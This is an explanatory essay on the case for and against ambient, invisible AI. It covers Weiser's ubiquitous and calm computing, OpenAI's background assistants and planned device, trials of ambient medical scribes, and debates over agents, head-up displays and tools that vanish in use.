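# Should AI fade into the background? The arguments for and against invisible, ubiquitous AI

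## What it means for AI to fade into the background

Background AI is AI that works without holding the user's attention. Some is built into ordinary products, such as an email program that sorts incoming messages. Some senses what happens in a room, and some runs as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking its own actions over many steps. Some designers and companies think advanced AI should mostly end up this way. They believe people should forget they are using a good AI system, much as people forget they are wearing glasses.

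The idea of computers fading into the background predates today's AI systems. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre PARC in California, worked on a programme he called ubiquitous computing, which would spread many computers through the environment so that none was the centre of attention. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) opens with a sentence that designers still quote: "The most profound technologies are those that disappear."

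### Writing and electric motors

Weiser's first example was writing, perhaps the oldest information technology. In industrial countries it is everywhere, on street signs, billboards and even sweet wrappers. People don't have to attend to all this text, but they can take in its meaning at a glance. The personal computer of 1991, by contrast, required users to learn jargon that had no bearing on the task at hand, even though manufacturers had sold more than 50 million of them. Weiser compared this stage to the early days of writing, when a scribe had to be as expert in ink and clay tablets as in the script itself.

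Weiser's other example was the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical workshop had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors then let manufacturers give each machine its own, and later put many motors into one machine. Weiser found 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that push or pull a part, such as a door lock) in the shop manual of a typical car. He wrote that a driver who paid close attention might notice whenever one of them started, but that there would be no point.

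Weiser attributed disappearance to human psychology rather than technology. When people learn something well enough, they stop being aware of it. Someone who glances at a street sign, for example, takes in the name without noticing that they are reading. Weiser found the same observation in the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "compiling", and in Martin Heidegger, who called a tool in this condition "ready-to-hand". He argued that people can use things without thinking, and focus on new goals, only when those things disappear in this way. This state can be called "disappearance in use", since the person is attending to the task rather than the tool.

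People overlook the letters and the solenoid for different reasons, though. Readers spend years learning to read, so they stop noticing letters that are in plain sight on the wrapper. Drivers don't notice the solenoid in a car door because the manufacturer put it behind a panel. Weiser expected computers to disappear in both ways, with most becoming "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor", but his psychological account explains only why people stop noticing what they can see. It also applies only to tools that stay the same, as letters do. An AI system can answer the same request differently on different days, and its maker can replace the underlying model. A user may therefore stop noticing the system without having mastered it as a reader masters reading.

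Weiser's group built machines in three sizes, called tabs, pads and boards, which were roughly as big as a sticky note, a sheet of paper and a blackboard. He wanted hundreds of them in every room. Clip-on badges tracked where people were, so doors opened only to the right wearer and phone calls rang in whichever office the person was in. He stressed that none of this required a revolution in artificial intelligence. He regarded virtual reality as the opposite of his programme because it shuts the user inside the computer, and he considered talking software assistants, then called "knowledge navigators", only a transitional step.

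### The edge of attention

John Seely Brown, a colleague of Weiser's at PARC, used the word "periphery" for what people sense without attending to it. In the mid-1990s, he and Weiser turned this idea into a design principle called calm technology, in which technology stays at the edge of attention and moves to the centre only when the person needs it. Their example was the noise of a car engine. A driver does not notice it on an ordinary trip but hears at once when it changes, so she must have been tuned to it all along.

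Weiser's 1991 article already contains several devices of this sort, in a story about an imaginary office worker named Sal. An indicator shows her how busy her company's East Coast office is that morning. A light by the door blinks when there is fresh coffee. Miniature copies of a colleague's electronic pages, too small to read, sit in a corner of her desk, and she sees out of the corner of her eye that they have changed. She can enlarge them if she wants to know more.

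Sal can perceive the miniature pages, unlike the solenoid in the car door, and she can bring them to the centre of her attention whenever she likes. Calm technology keeps a way back to the user's attention, so its designers must decide when the device should take it, which is hard to get right. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched an assistant called dots that works in the background and alerts the user when it finds something useful. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, recalled that an early version warned him of a meeting three minutes before it began, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

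### Four things that can become invisible

The phrase "invisible AI" can refer to any of the following:

- The device or interface. The user has no screen, menu or app to operate.
- The tool in the user's attention. The user may have the interface in view and still not think about it, which is disappearance in use.
- The fact that AI is involved. Someone does not know that AI wrote, ranked or decided something.
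- The record of what the AI did. Nobody can find out afterwards what it read, what it changed or why.

An AI system is transparent, in the sense of being open to inspection, only if people can find out that AI is involved and reconstruct what it did. Philosophers also call a tool transparent when its users stop noticing it, which is nearly the opposite. A system can be entirely open to inspection without having an interface, and a crowded dashboard does not guarantee that openness.

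An email assistant shows how separate the four are. Dots can connect to a user's email and calendar, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that drafts an email and waits for approval before sending it. Suppose the user asks for the draft by phone from her car, which OpenAI allows. She has no email program in front of her, but she can still listen to the whole draft, the message can say that AI wrote it, and a log can record the whole exchange.

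If the email program is back on the screen with a large approval button, and she gets forty drafts a day, then after some weeks she will press the button while thinking about lunch. She will have stopped paying attention to the tool, even though the software is the same and the notice and the log are still in place.

A more careful user might rewrite half of each draft and keep every version. The recipient of the email sees only her name, so the AI is invisible to him but not to anyone on her side. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so when a user copies her dot into a thread about a meeting, the others will be able to see the extra address. Whether they recognise it as an AI system depends on how clearly the address and the messages identify it as one.

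An AI system can be visible while it works and still leave no record of what it did. For example, an assistant might work in an open window while the user watches, and sign its messages as AI, but keep no history of what it opened or archived. The user might notice the missing history only when a client asks, three months later, why his message never got an answer.

OpenAI's dots run on a cloud computer and keep working when the user is offline, but the user can watch that computer's screen live, as NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces Dots That Keep Working After You Log Off* (2026) describes. OpenAI adds that users can see which tasks are in progress, what the dot is monitoring, and recent results. Dots are therefore meant to work outside the user's attention while staying open to her inspection. However, a list of tasks and results is less than a full record, and it doesn't help the people she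 corresponds with.

Weiser saw early that the record mattered. Hundreds of sensing computers in every room could, he warned, make earlier totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy", and a single rogue tab could record everything that happened around it. Besides encryption, he liked a proposal by Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar can break through a locked door but leaves evidence of having done so, and an intruder in a computer should likewise leave the digital equivalent of fingerprints. The man who wanted computers to vanish wanted the traces of a break-in to stay. (Later designers went further with "seamful" design, which deliberately lets users see and use a system's joins and limits.)

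### What designers and companies propose now

Product designers have applied Weiser's language to AI. *Where did the interface go?*, from the business-software company SAP, quotes his opening line and concludes that "the best interface may be no interface at all". It argues that someone who wants to know which sales are slipping has to click through dozens of screens, many of which serve the database rather than the user, and that if software can infer what people want, menus and dashboards only get in the way. In SAP's example, a manager walks into a meeting and finds the forecast, the risks and the client notes ready without having asked for them. Such software uses location, past behaviour and even silence as inputs.

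SAP's version of disappearance differs from Weiser's. For Weiser, people stop noticing a technology once they have learned it well, as readers stop noticing letters. SAP's manager has nothing to learn, because the software is supposed to anticipate what she needs. If it guesses wrong, she may have no controls for correcting it. SAP asks how people can keep their freedom and agency "when there's nothing left to touch", but leaves the question open.

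The designer Vitaly Friedman reaches a similar conclusion, though he starts out much less enthusiastic about AI. In *No, People Don't Want More AI In Their Life*, he argues that most people do not want more AI, and particularly not another separate tool whose output they must skim, verify, correct and generate again. He thinks they are served well by "AI-second" features, which are calm and ambient, fit into the way people already work, and take over the dull parts. To him, it hardly matters whether a company brands such a feature as AI. He also wants people to know where it helps them and insists that it work reliably every time, so it has to prove useful in a way that SAP's vanishing interface, at least as SAP presents it, does not.

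OpenAI presents dots as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or see that a television has become cheaper since the user bought it and prepare a refund request. Embiricos said dots do this through a function called proactive research. At regular intervals, the assistant reviews what it has on the user, including earlier conversations and connected files, looks into how it could be more useful, and makes a proposal. Early users complained that dots constantly asked for permission. OpenAI has since said that dots are less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, but still check before important actions.

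In an interview covered in Antena 3's *OpenAI construiește o nouă „casă” pentru AI*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for new hardware on the grounds that phones and laptops suit people but constrain AI systems. He finds it a little absurd that a computer spends energy drawing a screen for a human, and that the AI then has to read that screen when it could get the data directly. Much of his life also happens away from a computer. He said he could leave his phone on the table to record a conversation, but that would be awkward, partly because nobody could be sure when it was recording. And if someone else walked in, the AI would not understand that it should keep quiet about a secret it had just heard.

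### The OpenAI and Jony Ive device

Altman's partner in this is Jony Ive, the former head of design at Apple. In May 2025 OpenAI announced it was buying io Products, a small hardware company Ive had founded, for $6.5 billion. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 400 people now work in OpenAI's hardware group, while Ive leads the project from outside through his firm, LoveFrom.

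OpenAI has said very little publicly about its devices. In an October 2026 court filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, it referred to "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". The filing is part of a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets for its hardware. OpenAI denies this and has agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues.

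The rest is press reporting, much of it from unnamed sources. In February 2026 The Information described a smart speaker, due in early 2027, with a camera that learns about its users and their surroundings. It also reported that a lamp was in development and glasses were under consideration, and MacRumors repeated the story in *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July Bloomberg reported a speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, but no screen, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, summed up as "built to feel alive". An unnamed source told Herrera that the design of the first device was final. By October Bloomberg had also reported that the speaker would be doughnut-shaped and sell for more than $300. The magazine Entrevue rightly cautions that none of these features is official.

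Even OpenAI's motive for building the device is in dispute. Tony Fadell, who worked with Ive at Apple and helped create the iPod, believes OpenAI wants its own microphones, cameras and location sensors because Apple's privacy rules prevent it from getting such data from the iPhone. Edwards (2026) reported this in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* in late November, when it was still unclear what the device would look like or do, and Fadell was speculating about both.

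If Bloomberg's description is accurate, the device would hide little besides its interface. A speaker that moves by itself and acts as a companion would hardly stay at the edge of attention, and Weiser might have seen it as one more box that draws people's attention. Entrevue similarly argues that having no screen does not guarantee peace of mind.

Such a speaker would also be more visible to some people than to others. Its owner knows that it contains a camera and an AI system, but a dinner guest may take it for an ordinary loudspeaker. Neither may be able to find out later what it recorded. Visibility also depends on the task. OpenAI lets a dot watch prices unprompted but has the user approve every purchase. Asking whether AI should fade into the background therefore means asking which of the four things designers should hide (the interface, the tool's presence in the user's attention,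 the involvement of AI or the record of what it did), from whom, and for which tasks.

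## The case for AI that does not ask for attention

The main argument for background AI is about attention, and it has four steps:

1. People have a limited amount of attention, and more and more things compete for it.
2. Operating an AI system, writing prompts for it and reading its output all use up attention.
3. A tool that needs no attention leaves the user's attention free for the task.
4. So, other things equal, an AI system should need as little attention as possible.

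Augmented reality glasses and headsets lay digital information over the user's view. *Ambient Analytics* (Hubenschmid, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers usually make such displays stand out, so someone who wore the glasses all day could end up surrounded by notifications. Attention is also hard to split. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026), which applies calm technology to household robots, notes that what people call multitasking is mostly fast switching between tasks.

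A chatbot still takes attention after it has answered because, as Friedman complains, users have to check and correct the answer. He doesn't measure this work, but an answer generated in seconds can take minutes to check.

A runner trying to hold a steady pace illustrates the third step. She can keep glancing at her watch, or a display on the track can show her pace where she is already looking. Hubenschmid and colleagues cite a study in which runners kept their pace at least as steady with displays on the track as with a smartwatch.

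"Other things equal" covers several conditions, though. The quieter tool must do the job as well as the noisier one, and its user must be just as able to catch its mistakes and to do the job without it. Other people it affects must have the same chance to refuse, as patients should before a doctor records them. The attention must also be worth saving. A doctor may work out what she thinks about a patient while writing up the visit, which makes writing the note part of the task. And she must be able to spend the attention she saves on something she cares about. If her employer gives her more appointments instead, she may be no better off.

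### What interruptions cost

An interruption takes some attention even when the user ignores it. Mehrotra and Musolesi's survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a model in which the user detects an alert, works out what it requires, and then fits it in with what she was doing. Someone who reads a message and swipes it away has already gone through the first two stages.

Getting back to work takes effort too. In an experiment by Edwards and Gronlund, people remembered a task less well after an interruption than when they had worked without a break, and they needed time before they could resume it. The memory result appears to contradict the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik's 1927 finding that people recalled interrupted practical tasks, such as sketching a vase or threading beads, better than uninterrupted ones. But she did not ask them to resume the tasks, which people at work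 have to do.

In other experiments covered by the survey, interruptions could make people slower and more error-prone on complex computing tasks, and left them annoyed and anxious. Mehrotra and Musolesi's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so designers can't use it to estimate how much avoiding each alert would help.

The survey doesn't support removing all alerts, either. People find an interruption less disruptive when it is highly relevant to what they are doing, and they will put up with some interruptions to avoid missing something important. Designers have therefore tried to make phones delay alerts until a good moment. Phones detect when their owners are free by monitoring their behaviour, partly through sensors, so reducing interruptions may require more monitoring.

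People also get used to alerts. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya give the example of "alarm fatigue" in hospitals, where staff hear so many alarms from medical devices that they start ignoring critical ones. Staff are more likely to respond to an alarm from a device that is usually quiet.

### When a tool can leave the user's attention

Friedman says people want features to be fast and predictable as well as reliable. These are also roughly the qualities a tool needs before a user can stop paying attention to it. If it often makes mistakes, she has to check every result. If it is slow, she has to wait. If she can't predict how it will respond, she doesn't know when it is safe to look away. Friedman adds that people compare software with other software rather than with people, so a company can't excuse an unreliable feature by saying that a human assistant would make mistakes too.

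A quiet tool can also be harder to use when somebody needs it. Hubenschmid and colleagues imagine a house in which light leaking through the gap around a door shows how much heat the room has lost that day. The residents could easily ignore the light, but they would need a more conventional display to find out what was wrong. *Unremarkable AI*, discussed below, describes a similar problem with doctors.

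### Ambient scribes

The best practical test of the attention argument so far is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record. In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, Gordon (2026), a family physician in New Jersey, describes using one. She asks the patient's permission, starts an app on her phone and puts the phone on the desk. The software tells the speakers' voices apart, and after the visit a language model turns the transcript into a note in the standard medical format. The scribe saves her time, but she values it more for letting her look at the patient instead of the screen.

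A scribe still needs some attention. Physicians at Washington University in St. Louis get a draft within a minute, but they still have to obtain consent, open the app and review the note, according to WashU's (2026) announcement of the software. The scribe mostly moves work from the visit to afterward. Gordon's scribe also runs on her own phone, so messages from her book club have pinged during a recording.

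*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports on a study in Singapore in which observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, the clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the time, up from 69.6%, and spent 4.5 minutes on documentation instead of 5.3. The visits were no shorter. Of 39 patients who answered a survey, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The study was small and not randomised, but it directly tested the third step of the argument, and the clinicians gave some of the freed attention to the patient.

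Two randomised trials appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or neither for two months. Physicians with Nabla cut their time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the time saved in those visits may be greater.

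The UCLA surveys showed a more consistent benefit. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, the DAX group improved by about 40 points relative to the control group and the Nabla group by about 32, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by about 0.3 points with DAX and 0.2 with Nabla. Lukac and colleagues treat these as secondary results that larger trials need to confirm.

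The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller, with 66 practitioners, but lasted 24 weeks. Everyone eventually received a scribe made by the company Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as a comparison for those who had begun (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Burnout, a main outcome in this trial, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), gives the fall as about 20%. Professional fulfilment hardly changed.

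The Wisconsin practitioners also spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes. Their work outside working hours seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but when Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

Larger studies that were not randomised also found modest time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five US hospitals. The users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, but no less time on records after hours. Europa Press's *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* reports that 902 physicians in another hospital system saved 1.2 minutes per visit after enrolling in a scribe programme. Frequent users saved 2.5 minutes.

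These savings are far below those in simulated visits, where *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that primary care providers spent 69% less time on documentation. One reason may be that many clinicians often leave the scribe off. In the five-hospital study, only 32% of users turned it on for more than half of their visits, and they saved three times as much documentation time.

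A person can also take the notes. In a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits, human scribes saved physicians about 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes saved 1.6, according to Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*. The argument for freeing physicians' attention supports hiring human scribes as much as using AI, although a hospital might prefer AI because of the cost.

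### Why burnout fell

Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-hospital study, thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to explain the whole drop in burnout that earlier studies found. Lower demands on attention might explain some of the rest. A physician who no longer has to listen, type and look at her patient at once could finish the day less tired even if she goes home at the same time. Ten Wisconsin practitioners interviewed after the trial described a lower mental load and more focus on the patient.

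Expectations could also explain the lower burnout. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who had hoped for relief may have been inclined to report it. The Wisconsin trial also admitted only people willing to use the technology. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of studies on AI and clinicians' workload, estimates a range of possible effects in a new setting that includes no improvement in burnout. I think lower burnout is likely among willing users but unproven for everyone else.

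### Errors in the notes

The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on burnout. UCLA physicians reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts "occasionally" on average, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed. In Wisconsin, a sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.97 for bringing information together. But Afshar and Baumann list the quality measure as "LLM-as-a-Judge", which suggests that a language model scored the notes.

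MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports that humans still write better notes, and quotes researchers who want independent evaluations before hospitals adopt scribes widely. Hospitals would have to repeat these evaluations, because a vendor can change its software at any time. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, and that the hospital gets no notice of updates. Their team checked every two weeks for sudden changes in how practitioners used the scribe and how long they spent on notes. They found no drift during the trial, but a physician who has learned when to trust her scribe may have to relearn this after an update.

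### A prediction in the corner of a slide

AI scribes took over a chore that doctors already disliked. AI that advises doctors on decisions has been less successful. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) reports that almost all such decision aids had failed in hospitals over the previous 30 years, even though many did well in laboratories. The researchers studied the decision to implant a ventricular assist device, a pump that takes over part of the heart's work in patients with severe heart failure.

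The older aids usually sat in separate systems, and someone had to type in each patient's data. One hospital had a nurse practitioner do this for a year, then gave up after two journal articles reported that the model was badly calibrated. Designers had also assumed that doctors would recognise when they needed help and go to a computer to get it, but the doctors considered most cases routine and often made decisions on ward rounds or in hallways. Senior physicians made the decisions, while more junior staff used the computers.

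Yang and colleagues therefore proposed showing the prediction at a meeting the doctors already attended. All three hospitals in the study held a weekly meeting about candidates for the pump. The software would produce the slides for this meeting from the medical records, with a small chart of the patient's predicted survival in the top right corner. The chart would be calm technology in Weiser and Brown's sense. Doctors could pass over it when it matched their own judgement. When it didn't, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and a nurse could point to the chart instead of contradicting a surgeon.

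The researchers interviewed 17 clinicians and showed the slides at meetings in two of the hospitals. None of those interviewed objected to having a prediction on the slides, and the junior staff liked the idea of automatic slides. But the hospitals would not allow slides about current patients, so the team used synthetic cases, and a long, awkward silence always followed. Some clinicians concluded from a chart that the pump would be futile, while others concluded from the same chart that the patient needed it immediately.

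Many of the doctors wanted to discuss the model instead of the patient, and asked whether clinical trials had validated it. Doctors who don't yet trust a model will focus on it, however small the chart is. The study makes a good case that doctors would see a prediction on a slide they already use, but it remained unknown whether the prediction would slow down the right decisions or improve any of them.

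### Quiet AI and posing as a person

Another argument for quiet AI is that it has less need to imitate people. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya draw on the designer Amber Case, who holds that machines should not act like humans and that technology can communicate without speaking. A household robot could play a short tune when it finishes a job or show a light while it works. If it never chats, its owner has less reason to treat it as a friend.

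Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya say these principles still need to be tested in experiments. Some of their own suggestions are also rather humanlike, such as having the robot play a sad tone when it needs help and use its gaze to show where it is going.

The argument also considers only the person who uses the AI. A doctor who reads an AI scribe's note years later may think a colleague wrote the words, as may the recipient of an AI-drafted email. A chatbot that identifies itself as a machine takes up more attention than a scribe, but it makes the AI's role clearer.

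### Quiet AI and engagement

Quiet AI also doesn't have to compete for people's time. An app that earns more the longer people look at it has a commercial reason to interrupt them, and Mehrotra and Musolesi note that many apps exploit people's tolerance by sending notifications they may not want. A company that sells AI scribes to hospitals has little reason to do this, because hospitals buy the software so that doctors will spend less time on screens.

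Such a product can still serve its maker, or whoever pays for it, in other ways. Nebius' *The doctor's AI will see you now* describes scribe companies moving into billing codes and medical orders. Shiv Rao, Abridge's chief executive, says its software can pick up a doctor's orders during the visit and place prescriptions or requests for X-rays. He also says selling to a large medical group means winning over its chief financial officer, who cares about the bottom line. In Wisconsin, professional coders rated the match between notes and billing diagnoses at 6.87 out of 10 for AI-drafted notes and 5.94 for human ones. Accurate codes are an improvement, but the hospital has a financial interest in them that the patient may not share.

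Gordon worries that health systems will use the time scribes save to fit in more patients, but there is little sign of this so far. Scribe users in the five-hospital study saw half a patient more per week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician, and the study of 902 physicians found no gain in productivity. However, the 16 minutes a day that scribes save leaves little room for extra appointments, and the pressure could grow if scribes become faster. A scribe that also chose the tests and billing codes would need even less of the doctor's attention, and she would have fewer chances to notice choices that suited the hospital better than the patient.

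## Tools that extend the user and agents that act for the user

An ambient scribe decides what belongs in a medical note, and an agent may decide which emails deserve an answer. The usual examples of technology that disappears, such as glasses, letters and electric motors, don't make decisions. Weiser formed his ideal by thinking about tools, so it may be a poor guide to systems that judge and act. He argued against software assistants in a 1992 talk and a 1993 essay, but mainly because he expected them to be too conspicuous.

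### Weiser's case against the digital butler

In the early 1990s, some researchers hoped to build "interface agents", programs that would learn a user's habits and goals and help her. They often compared such a program to a long-serving English butler. Weiser (1992), in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, called ubiquitous computing "something altogether different, even opposed". He thought people are at their best when they are absorbed in a task, like an athlete in good form or an experienced driver who talks and reads road signs at 65 miles an hour. He wanted computers to strengthen that absorption and thought an assistant would only get "underfoot".

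Weiser's best example was a pilot who has to avoid another aircraft. An agent would act as a co-pilot that watches the situation and calls out instructions such as "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser instead wanted a cockpit that continuously shows the surrounding airspace in the background. The pilot would always know where the other aircraft were and would avoid them on her own, as people avoid walking into walls.

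Weiser also thought the agent's designers were wrong about people. He believed people mostly muddle through, take opportunities as they come and never do exactly the same thing twice, while the designers assumed that people know what they want and need a clever assistant to get it for them. The designers also assumed that being in command helps. Weiser replied that good leaders coach and enable rather than give orders, and that presidents have little control over their own bureaucracies.

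A year later, Weiser's *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993) extended the complaint to multimedia, virtual reality, voice commands and software that grants wishes like a genie, all of which make the computer visible. Weiser described the ideal agent as a human being, "only more obedient", and asked why a computer should resemble a human when aeroplanes don't resemble birds. He pointed out that people often misunderstand each other, and that even a team of two takes time and attention to run. He thought a computer that users must talk to, command or have a relationship with would take up too much of their attention.

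The pilot example favors Weiser's side a little. A pilot who is busy with a fuel warning may miss a background display, however good it is, but she will hear a shouted instruction. Calm technology, which Weiser developed later, allows for this. He also told the 1992 audience that he wanted an "intuitive or anticipatory computer, that needs no commands". But a computer can anticipate what someone needs only by inferring what she is trying to do, and Weiser objected to agents because they lack the human context for this. The manager in SAP's example, who finds her forecast ready before the meeting, has an anticipatory computer. It is hard to say whether it extends her abilities or is an agent that silently acts for her.

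Weiser's last slide separated two questions: whether designers should aim for invisibility or explicit interaction, and whether they should spread help through the user's surroundings or concentrate expertise in one place. He could reject the agents of 1992 on both counts because they were highly visible and concentrated expertise. OpenAI's dots also concentrate expertise, but they do much of their work out of sight. Weiser saw this possibility, because he listed "A good butler is also invisible" among the problems with his own position. He wanted invisibility to make the person more aware and more capable, and a background agent can be invisible without doing either.

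### Copilots and head-up displays

Companies now sell many AI systems as "copilots", and some designers have gone back to the slides from Weiser's 1992 talk. Geoffrey Litt's *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025) calls the talk one of the best critiques of modern AI design. Litt adds that the event, at the MIT Media Lab, had a human butler on stage to represent an agent, and that everyone except Weiser was excited. His alternative is the head-up display, or HUD, a transparent panel that overlays the horizon and altitude on the pilot's view, so that she is aware of more without having to talk to it. A few months later, Robin Sloan's *Eyeballs, not assistants* (2025) revived another part of the talk, in which Weiser urged designers to model computers on eyeballs and hands. Sloan also declared himself "ice cold" on agents, but put off giving his reasons.

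Litt's everyday example, which he takes from the researcher Jeffrey Heer, is spellcheck. It underlines misspelled words rather than discussing spelling with the writer, and in effect gives her a new sense for misspellings. Litt does something similar when he programs. He could ask an agent to fix a bug, but he sometimes gets more from asking AI to build a display of how the program runs, as he did for an interpreter of the programming language Prolog. After the bug is fixed, he can still use the display to understand the program better and to spot problems he wasn't looking for.

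Litt accepts that routine, predictable work may suit delegation, and would keep HUDs for experts attempting something unusual. Pilots, for example, let an autopilot keep the plane straight and level, but a pilot who must land in the Hudson River after hitting a flock of birds takes manual control and needs excellent instruments. Litt admits that it is tricky to say when to delegate and when to use a HUD.

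Knowing when the user should take over from an automated system is harder with email than with flying. A pilot knows at once that a bird strike has ended the routine part of a flight, but a message in which a client of ten years cancels her contract may look like forty others until somebody reads it. If an agent does the reading, it also decides which messages are routine, and the user takes over only if the agent recognizes that a message isn't.

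### The hammer and the cane

Weiser and Litt want technology that is "ready-to-hand" in Heidegger's sense. Heidegger's example, in *Being and Time* (1927), is a skilled carpenter. Michael Wheeler explains in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* that while the hammering goes well, the carpenter is aware of the hammering but not of the hammer, the nails or the bench as separate objects. If the hammer breaks, it becomes "un-ready-to-hand", and she notices it as damaged equipment. It becomes "present-at-hand" when someone stands back and studies it as an object with a certain size and weight. Heer and Khooshabeh, in *Seeing the Invisible*, repeat a version for computer users, in which nobody thinks about the mouse until it runs off the edge of its pad.

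Maurice Merleau-Ponty added the example of a blind person with a cane, which Weiser borrowed in 1993. Once she has mastered the cane, she feels the street through it without noticing the cane itself, much as sighted people see without noticing their eyes.

The cane's user still makes the decisions, however. When the tip meets a kerb, she feels how high it is and chooses whether to step up or go round. She has stopped noticing only the cane itself. If she instead asks an agent to get her to the station, it finds out about roadworks, compares the alternatives and books a taxi. She no longer perceives the roadworks or weighs the alternatives, and if she stops paying attention to the agent, she also becomes unaware of what it finds and decides for her.

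An agent's mistakes are also easier to miss than a tool's. People normally stop noticing a tool as they use it, but notice it again when it fails. A loose hammer head interrupts the carpenter because she is the one hammering. A user whose agent is answering her mail is busy with something else, so a bad reply doesn't interrupt her, and someone has to design a way to alert her.

Heer and Khooshabeh distinguish "invisibility-in-use" from "infrastructural invisibility", where people rely on something without thinking about it, as computer users rely on logic gates. A background agent is closer to infrastructure, because its user doesn't work through it and hasn't mastered it. Heer and Khooshabeh also write that "Invisibility itself is amoral", because people can use a weapon as unthinkingly as a pencil, so an argument for making an agent invisible has to start from the good the agent does.

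### Smart machines that vanish in use

Wheeler finds a danger even in AI that people use closely, like a tool, in phones and wearable devices. He leaves aside self-driving cars and other autonomous machines.

Wheeler argues that even software sophisticated enough to categorise and reason can go unnoticed in use, because the brain does both all the time without its owner noticing and, as with the hammer, people can also stop noticing things outside the body. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) describes the North Sense, a small device fixed to the chest that vibrates when the wearer faces magnetic north. One of its developers reported that after several weeks he sometimes failed to feel the vibrations, although the device was working.

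Deep learning networks learn from examples to sort things into categories, but they sometimes sort differently from people. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took a network that could recognize pictures of cars and altered some of the pictures so slightly that people saw no difference. The network classified the altered pictures as not cars. Developers can retrain a network on such pictures, but Wheeler expects that other altered pictures will still fool it.

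He then imagines a shopping trolley with a display that uses colours to show how healthy each product is. An earlier trolley that showed simple nutritional information changed what people bought. In Wheeler's version, a deep learning network classifies the products, and an experienced shopper follows the colours without thinking about them. When the network classifies a snack differently from how she would have, she puts the wrong one in the trolley and never notices. The mistake matters little for a few snacks, but people also use AI in decisions about health and money.

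The altered car pictures are weak evidence about shopping, because researchers designed them to fool the network, whereas a supermarket shelf holds ordinary groceries. But Wheeler's argument doesn't depend on them, since any classifier makes some mistakes, and a shopper who has stopped thinking about the display is less likely to notice them.

This poses a problem for Litt. Wheeler thinks a user would probably stay aware of an assistant that talks to her, but might absorb information from a head-mounted display without noticing where it came from. If the display classified people or situations, a wrong label could change how she treated someone before she had a chance to question it. An aircraft's HUD shows measurements such as altitude, whereas a label marking someone as trustworthy is a judgement, even though the user makes the final decision. Litt's debugger falls somewhere between, since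 it shows what a program does but AI wrote the code that selects what to show.

Making the AI more noticeable can help with unfamiliar work. Reicherts and Rogers, whose 2020 study Wheeler discusses, gave people without expertise a conversational guide to choosing charts in the data-analysis program Tableau (a hidden person played the part of the software). They concluded that such prompting suits new or open-ended tasks, while an ordinary graphical interface suits people who know what they are looking for. This leaves Wheeler with a design problem, because designers have good reason to make the AI smooth and unobtrusive in familiar tasks, where users are least likely to notice its mistakes. Calls for the AI to interrupt users are unlikely to succeed when it usually performs well. Interruptions might also explain little, since often nobody can say why a network chose a category.

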